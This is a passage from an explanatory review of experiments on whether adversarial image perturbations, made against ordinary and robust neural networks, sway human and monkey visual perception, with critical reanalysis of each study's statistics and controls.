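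| ResNet V2 50: correct on flipped pictures | 93% | 91% | 85% |
| ResNet V2 50: correct on perturbed pictures | 8.7% | 9.4% | 13% |
| ResNet V2 50: gave the target on perturbed pictures | 87% | 85% | 57% |
| Inception V3: correct on clean pictures | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Inception V3: correct on flipped pictures | 95% | 92% | 94% |
| Inception V3: correct on perturbed pictures | 6.0% | 6.9% | 17% |
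| Inception V3: gave the target on perturbed pictures | 89% | 87% | 74% |

Both networks gave the target for at most 1.5% of the pictures with a flipped perturbation, so turning a perturbation upside down nearly eliminates its effect on a network. With perturbed vegetables, ResNet was right 13% of the time, gave the target 57% of the time, and gave some other answer the remaining 30% of the time, an option the participants did not have.

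When neither answer was correct, people chose the target significantly more than half the time in all three image groups. The effect was strongest for hazards and weakest for vegetables.

When a correct answer was available, people made more mistakes on perturbed pictures. Of the 35 people who took the pets task, 29 were less accurate on perturbed pictures than on clean ones, and 22 were less accurate on perturbed pictures than on pictures with flipped perturbations. If each person's result were a coin toss, 29 or more out of 35 would occur in about one in 17,000 experiments, but 22 or more would occur in about 9% of them. The second count is therefore weak evidence that the perturbations did more harm than flipped ones.

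The researchers based their tests on accuracy averaged over all trials, which, unlike a count of people, reflects how much worse each person did. People were less accurate on perturbed pictures than on flipped ones for pets and vegetables (*p* < 0.001 for both), while the result for hazards was borderline (*p* = 0.05).

Veerabadran and colleagues compared participants' error rates on perturbed and flipped pictures across all three tasks. The error rate was higher on perturbed pictures, by an estimated 4 to 9 percentage points. For the two networks in the table, the difference was 72 to 89 points. The estimate for people is less certain than it looks, because its 91 error rates come from only 38 people, most of whom did two or three of the tasks.

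Experiment 1 in the 2023 paper by Veerabadran and colleagues uses the same data as the 2018 paper, according to its data statement, so it does not independently confirm the earlier result. All seven researchers on the 2018 paper are among the eleven on the 2023 paper. No independent group appears to have published a replication. The reanalysis by Dujmović and colleagues covers different experiments, those of Zhou and Firestone.

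### Response times

Elsayed and colleagues also looked for signs that people were confident in the answers the perturbations favoured. When neither answer was correct, people answered fastest for hazards, then pets, then vegetables. The perturbations also swayed them most for hazards and least for vegetables. The researchers report a correlation of −1 between response time and the strength of the effect, and take it to mean that people felt surer when the perturbation worked better. But this correlation comes from only three averages, one per group, and people might simply decide faster between "spider" and "snake" than between "broccoli" and "cabbage". The researchers say they found the same relationship within groups, which would be better evidence because the two answer choices stay the same.

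When a correct answer was available, people instead took longer on average to respond to perturbed pictures than to clean or flipped ones, though only two of the comparisons were statistically significant. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that features of the true class and the target compete when both are possible answers. A cat perturbed to resemble a dog still looks mostly like a cat, so the dog features slow the decision. In a picture of an airplane, where neither "cat" nor "dog" is correct, the same features give people their only reason to prefer one answer. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers came up with it after seeing the results.

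### Visible patterns and covered detail

The budget was four times the common setting of 8, and participants could see the patterns, so the experiment could not test whether people respond to changes too faint to notice. Veerabadran and colleagues note this limitation and used budgets of 2 to 16 in their later experiments.

The forced choice also limits the result. People couldn't answer "airplane" or "no idea", so the experiment doesn't measure how often they would spontaneously call an airplane a dog. Two-way choices are good at detecting traces of information that people would never volunteer. Lepori and Firestone (2022) mention a similar effect in memory tests, where people who report the wrong location for an object can still do better than chance on a second or third guess.

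The flipped pictures are also a weaker control than they seem. An attack meant to stop a network from answering "cat" might work partly by scrambling the outline of the cat's ears. Turned upside down, the same pattern might fall on the carpet and leave the ears intact. The perturbed picture would then be harder to recognise than the flipped one, even if the pattern contained nothing dog-like. Elsayed and colleagues informally inspected their images and found that the attack broke up some edges of objects, sharpened others, changed textures and exploited dark areas, where a small change is easier to see. Some of these changes could add features of the target class, but breaking up edges may only remove features of the true class.

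Flipping perturbations from top to bottom has another drawback, because the upper and lower parts of a photograph tend to differ. Veerabadran and colleagues therefore flipped them from left to right in a later experiment.

This objection applies much less to the condition in which both possible answers were wrong. Covering up parts of an airplane can make it harder to recognise, but it gives people no reason to favour whichever answer, "dog" or "cat", the attack was aimed at. This condition therefore provides the best evidence that perturbations push people towards a particular answer. The higher error rate on perturbed cats and dogs could come from the same push, from lost detail or from both.

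### More time to look

The paper's earlier title was bolder and described the images as fooling "both Human and Computer Vision". The published title refers to "Time-Limited Humans". In slides from September 2018, Elsayed and colleagues conclude that the effect "mostly vanishes" when people can look for longer. They add that even with limited time, people are much more robust than networks.

At that point, there was little evidence from longer viewing. After the experiment, the researchers sent an email survey that 13 participants answered, and they report the result for only one image, a perturbed spider. In the brief viewing, four of the six people who saw it called it a snake, but none of the 13 did when they could take their time. The spider isn't a typical case, because the researchers picked it as an example of a picture that often fooled people. They also invite readers to check that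 the printed images still show what they originally showed. This evidence reasonably supports their view that most of the pictures hadn't changed class, but it would not reveal a small rise in errors.

Veerabadran and colleagues later tested this with 50 people recruited online, who chose between cat and dog with no time limit. They classified most of the perturbed pictures correctly, but their error rate was 13.5%, compared with 8.9% on the control pictures.

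The researchers take this as a sign that some of the original effect may have come from covering up useful detail. If a pattern hides the details that distinguish a cat from a dog, more viewing time won't help. The 4.6-point difference falls within the 4 to 9 points they estimated for brief viewing, which might suggest that the time limit mattered less than the 2018 paper implies. But the two figures aren't strictly comparable. The brief experiment took place in a dimmed room on one carefully timed screen and included three pairs of classes, while the online participants used their own screens and saw only cats and dogs. A real pull towards the wrong class could also persist with unlimited time, and this test can't distinguish it from lost detail.

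Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations, both based on feedback, for the part of the effect that does fade. The first is that people are more robust when they have more time, because feedback corrects the mistakes of the feedforward pass. If so, adding feedback might also make networks more robust, and Veerabadran and colleagues cite several studies in which networks with feedback resisted attacks better. The second is that people remain vulnerable however long they look, but attacks designed against networks without feedback don't transfer to a brain that is using it. In that case, images designed to fool a more brain-like network might also fool people, even after a long look.

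The effect might also fade simply because longer viewing gives people more evidence for the correct answer. A perturbation that influenced them just as strongly would then change fewer answers, as in the example of 75% and 99% accuracy, whether or not feedback had any special role. The experiment can't separate these possibilities, because shortening the exposure reduces both feedback and evidence. Researchers could make adversarial images using networks with and without feedback, with the same perturbation budget, and show both kinds to people with no time limit. If the images from networks with feedback fooled people more, that would favour the second explanation. If they didn't, the question would stay open, because the feedback in those networks might be too unlike the brain's.

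## People given as long as they like

Short exposures can reveal an influence that is too weak to show when people have time to look properly. Veerabadran and colleagues found such an influence without a time limit and with much smaller perturbations. They showed people two nearly identical versions of one picture, left both on the screen, and asked a question such as "Which image looks more cat-like?" People were slightly more likely than chance to pick the version that networks rated more cat-like, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 levels out of 255. They made few mistakes when they only had to name what a picture showed.

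### Comparing two versions of one picture

Someone asked to name a picture of an omelette will say "omelette", because nearly everything in the picture looks like an omelette and a faint trace of cat is too weak to change the answer. But when someone sees two versions of the picture side by side and has to choose which looks more like a cat, the omelette is the same in both and only the perturbations differ, so only they can consistently affect the choice.

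Signal detection theory puts this in a formula:

$$P(\text{choose version 1})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{s_1-s_2}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are how strongly, on average, each version gives the impression of "cat", *σ* is the random variation in that impression from one look to the next, and Φ is the share of a normal curve that lies below a given point. The omelette contributes equally to *s*₁ and *s*₂, so it doesn't affect the difference between them. If people choose version 1 in 52% of trials, that difference is about 0.07*σ*.

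When people name an image, the evidence for "omelette" competes with the evidence for "cat". By the same formula, a difference this small would lower their accuracy only from 99% to about 98.9%.

The participants worked online, at their own pace. Each made 96 real comparisons and 8 easy ones, such as unaltered pictures of a dog and a cat side by side, to catch people who weren't paying attention. The researchers told them to use their own judgment, but also that their answers would be compared with a machine's. Some may therefore have tried to guess the machine's answer, though Zhou and Firestone got almost the same results when they left the machine out of their instructions.

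Veerabadran and colleagues made the pictures by attacking six networks together, with budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16. People at home sit at different distances and angles from their screens, so the attack randomly rotated, shrank and shifted the picture at each step, much as Brown and colleagues had done for their toaster sticker.

### Experiments 2, 3 and 4

Three experiments used this method with different pairs of pictures. The table uses "cat" as the example target, and the last column averages over the four budgets.

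| Experiment | Original picture | One version | The other version | People | Choices of the expected version, above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A cat | Altered to be more cat-like to networks | Altered to be less cat-like to networks | 389 | 3 to 5 points |
| 3 | Something else | Altered towards "cat" | The same perturbation, flipped left to right | 396 | 5 to 7 points |
| 4 | Something else | Altered towards "cat" | Altered towards "truck" | 389 | 5 to 7 points |

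The question in Experiment 2 is the most natural, since anyone can say which of two cat pictures looks more like a cat. But the result could come from picture quality alone, because a perturbation might make a cat less cat-like to a network just by blurring it, and people would then choose the sharper picture.

In Experiment 3, the picture doesn't show the target, so just sharpening an omelette wouldn't make it look more like a cat. The flipped version again controls for the perturbation's strength and texture, more strictly than the upside-down flip in the 2018 experiment did. Even so, one perturbation may be easier to see than the other once added to the picture, and someone with no idea which omelette is more cat-like might pick the one that looks stranger. In a separate control test, the unflipped versions did look more distorted to people, but Veerabadran and colleagues report that this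 didn't explain the choices in Experiment 3.

Experiment 4 was designed to remove that problem. Participants saw a version altered towards "cat" next to one altered towards "truck". They were asked to choose the more cat-like version in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like one in others. Anyone who always picked the more distorted picture would give the expected answer to one question and the wrong answer to the other, and so average 50%. Participants did better than that, which was possible only if their choices changed with the question.

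Judging how cat-like an omelette looks is a strange task, and people may have had different ideas of what it meant, though this would probably weaken the effect, not create it. A more serious limitation is that all four pairs of targets matched an animal with a manufactured object: sheep and chair, dog and bottle, cat and truck, elephant and clock. People might choose an image as more cat-like because the perturbation added a soft, furry texture, or as more truck-like because it added straight lines, even if it contained nothing specific to cats or trucks. Testing "cat" against "dog" would help to settle this.

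### The size of the effect

People favoured the expected version for every target class in all three experiments, and the effect grew with the budget. At a budget of 2 in Experiment 4, they chose it 52% of the time, while a network that the researchers had not used to make the pictures chose it 85.3% of the time. Lapses in attention must have pulled people's average towards 50%, but not by much. If people had ignored the pictures on one trial in five, their rate on the other trials would still have been only 52.5%.

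An effect this small is visible only in a group. If the trials were split evenly between budgets, each person made 24 choices at a budget of 2. In 24 coin tosses, the share of heads typically differs from 50% by about 10 percentage points. Reliably detecting a 52% rate in one person would take nearly 5,000 choices. The 389 participants together made about 9,300, enough to make chance an unlikely explanation (*p* = 0.002).

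The effect didn't seem to come from a few unusual pictures or from the most visible perturbations. Pictures that strongly influenced a network that wasn't used to make them also tended to influence people more, but the correlations were weak (0.13, 0.29 and 0.18 in the three experiments). So an attacker would learn little from a network about which pictures work best on people.

Elsayed and Mozer, who worked on the experiments, report in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (2024) that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily. The researchers compare this to other findings that people can use signals too weak for them to be aware of.

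### A biased comparison and a wrong name

A 52% choice rate means the perturbation has very little effect on any one decision. It raises the chance that a person makes the choice the attacker wants from 50% to 52%, so the attacker still fails almost half the time.

Over a million such decisions, the attacker can expect 520,000 favourable answers instead of 500,000. Chance typically moves the total by no more than about 500, so an extra 20,000 would be unmistakable, although nobody could tell which answers the perturbation had changed. These figures assume that people would otherwise split evenly. If 90% already prefer one answer, the same influence in its favour raises the figure only to about 90.9%.

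A reviewer usually has to name what a picture shows, and the perturbations had little effect on that task. Veerabadran and colleagues also showed people single altered pictures and asked them to classify each one. People made relatively few errors, even at a perturbation budget of 16. The researchers conclude that the perturbations did not change what the pictures appeared to show. Elsayed and Mozer likewise say that people still see the original object clearly when machines no longer identify it.

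Statistical reliability is a poor guide to whether an attack can deceive a reviewer. A very low *p*-value means chance is unlikely to explain the effect, and even a tiny effect will produce one if the study has enough participants. To make a reviewer call an omelette a cat, a perturbation would have to influence them more than nearly everything else in the picture.

The risk might be greater when a picture is already hard to name. If a distant vehicle looks as much like a truck as a bus, a small change to the image might determine which one people choose. The paired experiments didn't test this, because the original object was not one of the answers and people never had to identify it. The cat-and-dog test with a budget of 32 comes closer to testing it, since errors rose even without a time limit, but lost detail may have caused some of that rise.

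### Influence at scale

Veerabadran and colleagues worry that someone could use such perturbations to influence large numbers of people. An attacker can generate them automatically and aim them at a chosen effect, and viewers may mistake them for ordinary image noise. Their results suggest that an attack could make a photograph of a politician look slightly more cat-like, and the researchers ask whether another attack could make the politician look more trustworthy.

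They acknowledge that they didn't test any such use. Their participants compared two versions of a picture and had to answer a question about it, whereas someone scrolling past a politician's photograph sees one version and may not be making any decision. An effect on how "cat-like" a picture looks also doesn't establish an effect on how "trustworthy" a person looks. The networks in these experiments learned to recognise objects, so an attacker would need a model that predicts people's impressions.

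Gebhardt, Willardt and colleagues (2025), in *Regressor-Guided Image Editing Shifts Emotion and Disengagement Timing in Social Media*, used a model of that kind for a benign purpose and without adversarial perturbations. They trained a network to predict how pleasant and how exciting people would find a picture, then used it to edit pictures to provoke less emotion, hoping this would help people spend less time online. In a test with 56 people, edits to the content, such as adding clothing or making people look older, made pictures more neutral without making them look worse, unlike adjustments to colour, contrast or style.

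Gebhardt's team then showed 188 people a simulated social media feed with either the edited or the original pictures. Total time in the feed did not differ between the two. Among people who left the feed, those who saw edited pictures seemed to leave earlier, but the team found this in an exploratory analysis, after its planned tests had shown no effect. The study doesn't support the idea that subtle edits change behaviour, but 188 people are far too few to rule out an effect of one or two percentage points.

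### Attention-based and convolutional networks

In Experiment 5, Veerabadran and colleagues tested whether a perturbation's influence on people depends on the type of network used to make it. A convolutional network slides small filters across the picture, so its early layers combine only neighbouring pixels. Its design borrows from what biologists know about the visual cortex. A self-attention network, often called a vision transformer, divides the picture into patches and can combine information from any of them at every layer, which is unlike anything known in the visual system. The researchers trained both types on the same pictures, and both classified about 86% of ImageNet test photographs correctly.

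They first repeated Experiment 4 with perturbations from each type of network. People chose the expected version 51.5% of the time when the perturbations came from convolutional networks and 52.5% when they came from attention-based ones. Both rates were above chance, but the difference between them was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.062).

Experiment 5 compared the two types of network directly. The 396 participants saw two versions of a picture, one made with each type, both altered towards the same target at a budget of 16. They chose the attention-based version as more like the target between 60% and 63% of the time.

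The researchers suggest that attention-based networks represent images more like people do because they rely more on shape. On pictures that combined the outline of one object with the texture of another, the attention-based network classified by shape 46.9% of the time and the convolutional one 41.7%. The attention-based network's perturbations also contained more edges, often along the outlines of objects, and people were slightly more likely to choose the version with more edges.

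But Experiment 5 lacks the safeguard of Experiment 4, because both versions had the same target and the question never changed. Someone who preferred the picture with clearer lines would also choose the attention-based version. The jump from a difference of 1 point to a lead of more than 10 suggests that part of the preference had little to do with the target, although the tests also differed in other ways. The researchers could have asked some participants which version looked *less* like a cat, because those who were just choosing clearer lines would have picked the same version as before.

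Later comparisons on other tasks gave mixed results on whether attention-based networks are closer to people than convolutional networks are. *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* reports that recent attention-based networks matched people's patterns of answers better. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* found a similar advantage, but it disappeared when only recent designs were compared.

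### Why people and networks lean the same way

Both types of network produced perturbations that influenced people, so Veerabadran and colleagues argue that the effect can't be mainly due to a resemblance between convolutional networks and the visual cortex. They propose that people and networks are both sensitive to the "higher-order statistics of natural images". Unlike average brightness or contrast, these are patterns that involve many pixels at once, such as the way a furry texture tends to end at a curved outline. A network can learn them from photographs and a person from everyday experience. A perturbation towards "cat" would then add a trace of the patterns that usually go with cats.

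This explanation fits the results, but the researchers reached it by elimination, without varying the statistics. The two types of network also learned from the same labels, which may have shaped what they had in common. A more direct test would remove one kind of pattern from the training pictures and check whether the resulting perturbations influenced people less.

### Later tests

Even if people and networks respond to some of the same patterns, they can disagree about what a picture shows. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues tested this with four robust models in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026). They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each designed to make two of the models confidently give different answers, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two models' labels, with no time limit.

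Each of the four models agreed with people about half the time, between 48.6% and 51.3%. These averages had to centre on 50% because the two models behind each picture always gave opposite answers, so every person agreed with exactly one of them. The figures show only that no model was much closer to people than the others. Better evidence of a gap between models and people comes from 17 other robust models that Reznik and colleagues had not used to make the pictures. On average, those models agreed with an individual person 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3%.

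Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, looked for pictures that would make people disagree with one another. They generated handwritten digits that networks found ambiguous, such as one between a 3 and a 7, and analysed answers from 246 people who could choose any digit from 0 to 9. For nearly 80% of the pictures, at least four in five answers were one of the two intended digits. These pictures could change people's answers because they were ambiguous from the start, whereas a perturbed picture of an omelette still plainly shows an omelette. The networks were still poor at predicting which pictures would divide people. The correlation between one network's uncertainty and people's disagreement was only 0.08, but it rose to 0.74 after Wei and colleagues trained the network on people's answers.

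No independent group appears to have repeated the paired experiments, with either the original networks or newer ones. Zhao and colleagues made their perturbations with networks trained on both pictures and text, but asked people only whether the pictures looked altered, not which of two versions looked more like the attacker's target.

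## Small changes that do alter what people see

People usually named the perturbed photographs described so far correctly when they had time to look at them. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) made perturbations that did change people's answers. ("Robustified ANNs" are robust models, and a "category percept" is the category a person sees in a picture.) When they used a robust model to alter a photograph of one animal towards another, people chose the intended animal 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. The same procedure with an ordinary network had almost no effect on people.

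### A choice of nine animals

The 119 participants worked online and classified each picture as a dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab or insect. In each trial they pressed a button in the centre of the screen, which drew their gaze there, and then saw a picture for 200 milliseconds. After a blank grey screen of the same length, nine buttons appeared in random positions, and participants had unlimited time to answer. Unlike the 2018 experiment by Elsayed and colleagues, this one did not use a mask to cut off further processing of the picture.

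Some trials showed only a blue triangle or circle. Anyone who got these wrong was presumably not paying attention, so the researchers used each person's error rate on these trials to correct their other results. The 60% is therefore an estimate for people who pay attention to every picture.

Gaziv and colleagues made the perturbations using four versions of one network, ResNet50. One had ordinary training, and the other three had adversarial training with budgets of 1, 3 and 10. These budgets limit the total length of the perturbation, a measure explained below, instead of the change to each pixel. For every photograph, they made one untargeted perturbation and a targeted one for each of the eight other animals.

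### Ordinary and robust models

With the robust model trained at 3 and a perturbation budget of 30, about 90% of people's answers to the untargeted pictures no longer named the original animal. Someone who pressed one of the nine buttons at random would miss the original animal 89% of the time. The result therefore means that people could no longer tell what the photograph had shown, but they may have seen either a different animal or no recognisable animal at all.

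The targeted pictures show that the changes do more than spoil the photograph, since a spoiled photograph would give nobody a reason to choose "crab" in particular. The 60% rate is more than five times chance. Blending the photograph with a real picture of the target animal had no such effect within the same budget. The rate of target choices passed 10% at a budget of 9 with the model trained at 3, 11 with the model trained at 10, and 47 with blending. The most lightly trained robust model did worse than blending.

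A network that is harder to fool makes a better tool for influencing people. Adversarial training penalises a network for changing its answer when someone adds any faint pattern, so the changes that still alter its answer tend to be larger and more organised, and often look like parts of the target. The attacks did fool the robust model, because their budget of 30 was ten times the one it had trained with. A second copy of the model, trained separately, gave wrong answers at about half the perturbation strength that people needed.

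The method did not depend on a particular set of photographs. People chose the target 51% of the time for pictures of the same nine animals from a different source, 55% for arbitrary pictures from the internet and social media, and 70% for random noise. The forced choice probably explains part of the noise result, since noise contains no other animal for people to see and the researchers say that many of the noise pictures were unconvincing.

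Viewing time made little difference between 100 and 800 milliseconds. Elsayed and colleagues suggested that feedback in the brain corrects mistaken first impressions. Such feedback would have had plenty of time to work in 800 milliseconds, but it did not correct people's mistakes here. However, Gaziv and colleagues did not report a test with unlimited viewing time.

The failure of the ordinary network doesn't contradict the slight influence that Veerabadran and colleagues found. They attacked six networks together, and they had people compare two versions of a picture, which is a far more sensitive test than having people name a single picture.

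### How large the changes were

Most experiments in the earlier sections limited how far any single pixel value could move. Gaziv and colleagues limited the length of the whole perturbation, which mathematicians call its ℓ₂ norm:

$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\delta_1^2+\delta_2^2+\dots+\delta_n^2}\;\le\;30$$

Their pictures were 224 pixels wide and 224 high, with three colour values per pixel, so *n* is 150,528. Each value runs from 0 to 1. If the perturbation changes every value equally, the change is

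$$\frac{30}{\sqrt{150{,}528}}\approx 0.077,$$

or about 20 levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255. When the changes are unequal, 20 is their root mean square, a kind of average that gives large changes extra weight.

A length of 30 still allows changes that a per-value budget of 20 does not. An attacker who leaves the rest of the picture alone can move a tenth of the values by 62 levels each, or turn 300 pixels from black to white, which is enough to darken an eye or sharpen a beak. A per-value budget of 20 lets the attacker change the whole picture, but no value by more than 20 levels.

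The table converts the budgets of three experiments, treating every picture as if it had the dimensions that Gaziv and colleagues used.

| Experiment | Stated limit | Typical change per value (0 to 255) | Total length | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veerabadran and colleagues, smallest budget | 2 per value | At most 2 | At most 3.0 | Chose the expected version of a pair 52% of the time |
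| Veerabadran and colleagues, largest budget | 16 per value | At most 16 | At most 24.3 | Made relatively few errors when naming single pictures |
| Gaziv and colleagues | Length of 30 | At most 20 | At most 30 | Chose the target animal 60% of the time |
| Elsayed and colleagues | 32 per value | At most 32 | At most 48.7 | Made 4 to 9 points more errors than with flipped perturbations |

Elsayed and colleagues allowed larger changes than Gaziv and colleagues, yet had far less effect. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but the size of the changes clearly doesn't explain the results. The ordinary network in the 2023 experiment is better evidence of this, because it had the same limit on the size of changes and the same task as the robust networks.

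The kind of limit may matter as well. Gaziv and colleagues made some targeted pictures with a per-value limit and judged by eye that the effects were comparable. But models *trained* under a per-value limit produced a significantly weaker effect.

Gaziv and colleagues call a length of 30 small because two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart and because random noise of length 30 doesn't stop people recognising objects. Neither comparison shows that people would overlook the change. Participants only had to say which animal they saw, not whether the picture looked altered.

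### Human faces and monkey faces

Researchers can also find effective changes without a robust model. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, altered grey pictures of human faces to look like monkey faces, monkey faces to look like human ones, and cloudy random patterns to look like human faces. They showed each picture to people for about a second or more, without a visual mask. Half the pictures were unaltered, and the researchers kept only participants who got more than 95% of those right.

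The researchers compared several ways of making the changes. The simplest blended a picture with the closest of 250 real pictures of the target kind. Another attacked 14 ordinary networks at once, much as Elsayed and colleagues had attacked ten. For the most elaborate, they fitted an ordinary network to predict the responses of 22 face-selective neurons in a macaque, then altered a human face until the predicted responses matched those to monkey faces.

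| Change | Most effective method | People who chose the target, largest budget | Most effective untargeted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human face to monkey face | Model of monkey neurons | 64% | 14% |
| Monkey face to human face | Blending, after lining up the two faces | 77% | 31% |
| Random pattern to human face | Plain blending | 94% | 18% |

Half of people's answers switched only when the typical change reached about 27 levels in the first case and 23 in the second. For random patterns, a change of about 8 was enough, perhaps because a pattern belongs to no category that could compete with "face". The instructions may also have contributed, since they asked whether each picture was a face, and people readily see faces in clouds.

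The attack on 14 ordinary networks hardly affected people even at the largest budget. The networks switched half their answers at a typical change of 1.4 levels per pixel for human faces and 2.1 for monkey faces. Yuan and colleagues report that people's threshold was over 100 times higher, but they measure it in mean squared error, which squares every change. Measured in levels per pixel, it was 11 to 19 times as high. This ratio probably still exaggerates the difference, because the researchers could optimise an attack against the networks directly but had to guess what would work on people.

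Two published figures for this experiment's budget also differ because researchers measure it differently. Yuan and colleagues' own formula gives total lengths of 12 to 25, while Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) report 21 to 43 for the same pictures in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*. The second range is √3 times the first because they count three colour values per pixel instead of one grey value. The typical change per value is the same in both cases.

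### Whether the person was fooled or the picture changed

In two of the three face tests, mixing in a real face worked best. It would be strange to call people vulnerable for seeing a face in a picture that contains one. The same doubt applies to the photographs that robust models altered. If most people see a bird in an altered photograph of a dog, the perturbation may have fooled them, or the picture may now show a bird.

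Gaziv and colleagues take the first view. The photograph was of a dog, they designed the change to produce a different answer, and random changes of the same size leave people unaffected. They compare the perturbations to "wormholes" that lead from one perception to a very different one nearby, and describe this sensitivity as undetected "bugs" in human vision. On this view, people have the same kind of weakness as networks, but it is harder to find. The 90% and 60% would then be lower limits, as the researchers say, because they should be able to find more of these changes with a more accurate model of human vision.

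On the second view, a person who answers "bird" has described the picture correctly. Guo and colleagues cite an argument by Tramèr and colleagues (2020) that lengths above 19 no longer reflect whether two pictures have the same content. With a budget above 20, an attacker can change people's answers without any model of vision, just by pasting in a small object of the target class. The blending test doesn't rule this out, because blending spreads a faint bird across the whole photograph, while pasting puts a clear one in a corner. Gaziv and colleagues also combined features of two target animals, such as a frog and a bird, in one picture, in ways that people could often recognise. If the second view is right, the robust model draws the target animal using small changes, and the experiment measures how little change it takes to turn one animal into another.

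The usual way to decide is to let other people look for longer. Elsayed and colleagues could call a hurried answer of "snake" a mistake because everyone who took their time saw a spider. This check fails if people keep seeing the bird however long they look, because then no human judgment contradicts "bird". Answers that barely change with viewing times up to 800 milliseconds suggest that this is the case, so the second view seems to describe the most successful pictures better.

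A reviewer usually wants to know what was in front of the camera, and someone who correctly describes an altered picture can still be wrong about that. Under the second view, people are vulnerable to this just as they are to any doctored photograph. It doesn't require a special flaw in their vision, and looking harder at the same picture won't correct the mistake.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found that attacks with a much smaller budget changed what people saw. In a standard test of robust models, they attacked their best network on the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8 per value, and it got 2,629 wrong. Three members of the team then classified those attacked pictures. Their accuracy averaged about 64%, which was 25% lower than on the clean versions of the same pictures.

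The team called an attacked picture valid if at least two of the four raters named it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. It called the other 727 invalid. In 39% of these, or about 280 of the 10,000 test pictures, the network and most of the raters gave the same wrong answer, and the team describes such pictures as clear depictions of the wrong class. The other 440 or so showed nothing clearly.

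Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would get about 90% of all 10,000 attacked pictures right, assuming they made no mistakes on those the network got right. They attribute the other 10% to invalid pictures. But the raters also got more than one in ten of the clean versions wrong, so three or four of those ten percentage points would have been lost even without an attack. There were only three raters, all researchers who knew what the attack does, and they saw the clean versions second, which may have helped them. CIFAR-10 pictures are also only 32 pixels wide, so a few altered pixels can make up a whole ear.

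Even so, the study undermines the assumption that a perturbation budget of 8 never changes the true class. Salvatore and colleagues state that the perturbations that fool networks don't fool humans, but this holds much better for ordinary networks than for robust ones. Such changes also affect robust models' scores, because a network that answers "cat" for a picture that now shows a cat is marked wrong if the original showed a dog. Without the 727 invalid pictures, the best network's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%.

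### Neurons that respond to changes people cannot see

Gaziv and colleagues had a reason to expect that small changes might affect people. Guo and colleagues had already found that neurons in a monkey's brain respond strongly to even smaller ones. They recorded from 21 sites in the inferior temporal cortex of a macaque, the last stage of the visual pathway that serves object recognition. For each site *i* they measured

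$$\tilde{s}_i(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{\sigma_i}\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\big|r_i(x)-r_i(x+\delta)\big|\Big]$$

Here *r*ᵢ is the site's response to a picture, and σᵢ is how much that response varies across unaltered pictures. The formula gives the largest change that a perturbation of length *ε* can cause, averaged over pictures, in units of σᵢ. The same formula works for a unit in an artificial network, so the site and the unit can be compared.

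Nobody can compute a neuron's gradient, so Guo and colleagues attacked a robust model fitted to the neurons. Each day they showed a monkey clean and perturbed pictures, refitted the model to the neurons' responses, and used it to make the next day's perturbations. Over six days the perturbations became much more effective.

The neurons were about ten times less sensitive than units in an ordinary ResNet50, but slightly more sensitive than units in two robust models. They may be even more sensitive than this, because the researchers could attack them only through an imperfect model. On average, a perturbation of length just over 2.5, a typical change of less than 2 levels, made a site respond as strongly to a picture from its least favoured category as to one from its favourite. Perturbations of length 10 made the sites fire about 310 times a second, compared with 216 for pictures from their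 favourite category.

These pictures did not usually look like the favourite category. In a separate test, 50 people saw two pictures in quick succession and said whether they were identical. When one had a perturbation of length 1, they were right 51% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. A change can therefore alter the responses of neurons deep in the visual system without people noticing. Guo and colleagues suggest that perception may be less robust than people assume, or that the brain corrects such errors when it combines the signals of many neurons. The results at a length of 30 give some support to the first idea, but the second seems more likely for changes as small as 1 or 2.5.

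In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025), Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues then tried to control chosen neurons in three macaques. They recorded responses to more than 10,000 photographs on the first day and fitted a robust model overnight. The next day they showed new photographs, altered to raise activity at particular sites without affecting neighbouring ones. One site fired between 54 and 294 times a second in response to unaltered photographs, and an average of 514 times a second in response to altered ones. Across the main experiments, the intended change was about 2.6 times as large as the side effects, though smaller than the model had predicted.

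The researchers describe the perturbations as nearly imperceptible, but they judged this by looking at the pictures, not by testing it. They also didn't test what the monkeys perceived or whether their behaviour changed. They suggest that many patterns of neural activity may correspond to the same perception, so even precise control of a few neurons might not change what an animal sees. Their experiment is good evidence that robust models capture something about the visual system, but it provides no evidence that a near-invisible change can make someone see a different object.

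### Pictures on which robust models disagree

The experiment by Reznik and colleagues, described in the previous section, is strong evidence that robust models don't sort pictures into categories in much the same way as people, even if these models can steer both neurons and people. Its four models matched people's choices only about half the time on 1,008 pictures, each designed to make two of the models disagree.

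People mostly gave the same answers, so the pictures were not just ambiguous. Reznik and colleagues compared each answer with the majority answer of the other nine people who saw the same picture, and the two matched 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. When all ten people agreed, or when people said they were certain, the models still matched them only about half the time.

The four models' scores had to average 50%, but one model could have scored far higher if the others scored lower. In a simulation where people's choices followed one model's probabilities, that model scored between 85.5% and 87.9%. None of the four came close to this with people's actual choices. They did better on pictures designed to make the other models disagree, scoring 64.6% to 72.0%, so much of the failure came from quirks of the particular models each picture targeted.

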